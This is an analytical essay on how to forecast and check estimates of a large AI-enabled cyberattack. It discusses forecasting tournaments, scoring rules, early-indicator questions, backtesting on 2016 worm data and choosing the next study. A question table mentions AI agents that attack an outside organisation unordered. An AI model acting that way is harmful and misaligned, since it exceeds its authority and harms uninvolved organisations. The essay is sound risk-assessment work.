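Some people are reliably good at short-term forecasting. In tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers forecast political and economic events, most of which had a clear outcome within about a year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers et al., 2015) found that the top 2% of forecasters in one year stayed well ahead in the next, which luck alone would not explain.

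Forecasting AI has been harder. In 2022, participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave about 2% and experts about 9%, and AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which reported these results in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), also found no clear link between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk. Choosing the best short-range forecasters would therefore not have settled the dispute about catastrophes.

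There is even less evidence about conditional forecasts, such as those in GovAI's survey. Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition never holds, and if the condition does hold, there is only one outcome to compare with the forecast.

### Why waiting does not settle the matter

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a large attack at 1% and another puts it at 3%. The table shows how much they would learn from a run of years without an attack, assuming the risk stays constant.

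| Years without a large attack | Chance of this if the risk is 1% | Chance of this if the risk is 3% | How strongly the evidence favours 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 50 | 61% | 22% | 2.8 to 1 |
| 100 | 37% | 5% | 7.7 to 1 |
| 147 | 23% | 1% | 20 to 1 |

An attack would not show which forecast is right either. An attack in any given year is three times as likely if the annual probability is 3% rather than 1%, so one attack would favour the higher forecast by only 3 to 1.

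The usual scores hardly distinguish between a forecaster who puts the yearly risk at 1% and one who puts it at 3%. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the true risk is 3%, the forecaster who says 3% has an expected score of 0.0291 a year, and the one who says 1% has 0.0295. But an insurer who believed the 1% figure would charge a third of the right premium.

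One way to check forecasters' low probabilities is to ask each forecaster hundreds of unrelated questions about rare events. If a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, about three should happen. If nine do, events the forecaster puts at 1% seem to happen about 3% of the time. This would test calibration, meaning whether events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, but not whether the forecaster understands cyberattacks.

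### Whether such probabilities mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should use such probabilities at all. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they consider three ways to justify a probability that AI will cause human extinction. The first is induction from how often similar events have happened, but no similar event has happened. The second is deduction from a well-tested theory, like the physics used to estimate the risk of asteroid impacts, but there is no such theory for AI. The third is subjective judgement, but nobody can show that a forecaster judges such rare events well.

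Their argument is weaker for cyberattacks than for extinction, since we can learn from past worms, outages and insurance claims. But if only NotPetya reached $10 billion in damage, the record alone is compatible with an annual probability anywhere from 0.1% to 20%. Models that might narrow the range still depend on subjective estimates of attackers' willingness to attack and of AI's effect. The objection therefore applies in full to the risk AI adds, since there is not yet a large AI-powered attack to count.

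Defenders of explicit numbers reply that decisions imply probabilities anyway. For example, a safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of a $20 billion attack pays for itself if that chance would otherwise be above 1% a year. A government that rejects the safeguard as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has said so. If officials state their numbers, others can at least ask why one says 0.5% and another says 5%.

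*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to test the common worry that numbers give vague judgements a false precision. Rounding the forecasts to the broad categories that intelligence analysts use, such as "unlikely", consistently made them less accurate, so the detail contained real information. On the US intelligence agencies' scale, however, a single category covers every probability from 1% to 5%. The finding that seven categories are too few for ordinary political questions does not show that anyone can tell 1% from 3% for a large cyberattack.

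Numerical probabilities also affect the people who give and receive them. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Contrary to critics' fears, those who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. But professionals who produced the numbers themselves became more overconfident, especially those who were poor at estimating.

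Explicit probabilities help people compare assumptions and find the source of a disagreement. They are a poor basis for a rule that depends on whether the risk is 1% or 3%, unless there is a way to check the numbers before an attack happens.

### Questions with earlier answers

Forecasters can answer questions about events that would make a large attack more likely. Each question should relate to one term of a risk model, so that a wrong forecast shows which part of the model to revise. These are possible examples, with answers due by the end of 2027:

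| Term of the model | Question |
|---|---|
| Attempts by criminals | Will security companies document ten ransomware attacks in which an AI agent did nearly all the work? |
| Attacks that nobody ordered | Will more than 100 AI agents again attack one outside organisation? |
| Chance of success | Will a model with published weights complete AISI's Zero Energy range? |
| Defence | Will Verizon's median time to install a patch fall to 32 days or less? |
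| Damage | Will Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre put the cost of one attack above £1.9 billion? |

Answers to such questions can be as informative as an attack. Suppose an optimist puts the yearly chance of a large attack at 1% and a pessimist puts it at 3%, mainly because they disagree about how fast openly published models will improve. The optimist gives a 20% chance that one of these models will complete Zero Energy by the deadline, and the pessimist gives 60%. If one does, that favours the pessimist by 3 to 1, as a large attack would. If none does, that favours the optimist by 2 to 1.

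The weak point is the connection between the early event and a large attack, because a pessimist who is right about the models could still be wrong about how much damage they lead to. Forecasters should therefore say in advance how each possible answer about the early event would change their estimate of a large attack.

### Running a model on data from 2016

Modellers can also test their method on the past. For example, they could give the model only information available in December 2016 and see what probability it produces for a $10 billion worm in 2017. Johansmeyer's data contain no major worm between 2009 and 2016, and eight years without one are compatible with any yearly probability up to about 31%. But in August 2016 the Shadow Brokers announced that they had stolen American hacking tools. A good model would produce a higher probability with this information than without it, and the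 test would show how much higher.

A model's overall probability of a large attack is the least informative result to check. Modellers could enter the WannaCry exploit and the share of unpatched machines, then compare the predicted number of infections with the actual 230,000. They could also check the model's predictions of how fast the worm spread, how many computers it reached within one company, and how much each infection cost. Several accurate intermediate results would be much better evidence that the model works than a high probability of a large attack in 2017.

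The main danger is hindsight, because every modeller knows what happened in 2017 and may choose inputs that predict it. A team could reduce this problem by using another case, such as the Conficker worm of 2008, to set its rules for choosing inputs, and then applying those rules unchanged to 2016.

The team should also run the model for quiet years, because testing only eventful years would favor models that always predict disaster. Even then, comparing predicted and actual totals would reveal only large errors. A model that gave a 15% chance of a large worm every year from 2009 to 2025 would predict two or three, while the record has at most one. But if 15% were correct, there would still be a 25% chance of seeing one or none.

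### Giving several teams the same scenario

A single team can't tell how much its result depends on its own analytical choices. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card to almost three times the odds. Teams modelling cyberattacks would have far less data and more choices to make.

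Several teams could estimate the risk from the same scenario, such as a worm in 2027, using the same definition of damage and the same assumption about which AI models are available. They would work separately and then exchange inputs. Suppose Team A estimates 2% and Team B estimates 12%. If Team A's model gives 10% with Team B's inputs, most of the disagreement is about the inputs, and better data could reduce it. If it still gives about 2%, the teams need to compare how their models work.

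Agreement between the teams would be weaker evidence than it looks, because they might all use Johansmeyer's damage figures or consult the same small group of experts, and so share any mistakes in those sources.

### Choosing the next study

Researchers can't run every useful study at once, so they need to know which would narrow the estimate most. Suppose expected damage is the product of four independent terms, each known to within the factor shown below, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Expected damage is then known to within a factor of 22 either way. The last column shows how far each study alone would reduce that factor.

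| Term | Known to within a factor of | After a study | Expected damage then known to within a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of serious attempts | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Chance of success | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Damage per attack | 3 | 1.5 | 19 |
| Effect of defence | 2 | 1.2 | 21 |

The most uncertain term has the largest effect on the width of the range, so even an excellent study of defence would barely narrow it. The best choice of study also depends on how likely each study is to work. On a logarithmic scale, the study of attempts would shorten the range by 24%, and the study of success by 12%. If the study of attempts has only a one-in-three chance of working, because willingness is hard to measure, its expected reduction falls to 8%, and the study of success becomes the better choice.

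A narrower estimate is valuable only if it could change what somebody does. For example, a safeguard might cost $100 million a year and halve the chance of a $20 billion attack. A government that thinks the yearly chance of the attack is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2.5% should buy the safeguard, for an average net gain of $50 million a year. If the government could learn the true figure from a study, it would save its money at 0.5% and still buy the safeguard at 2.5%. The average net gain would rise to $75 million a year, so the study would be worth up to $25 million a year. If the safeguard cost only $40 million a year, the government should buy it at either figure, and the study would be worth nothing for that decision.
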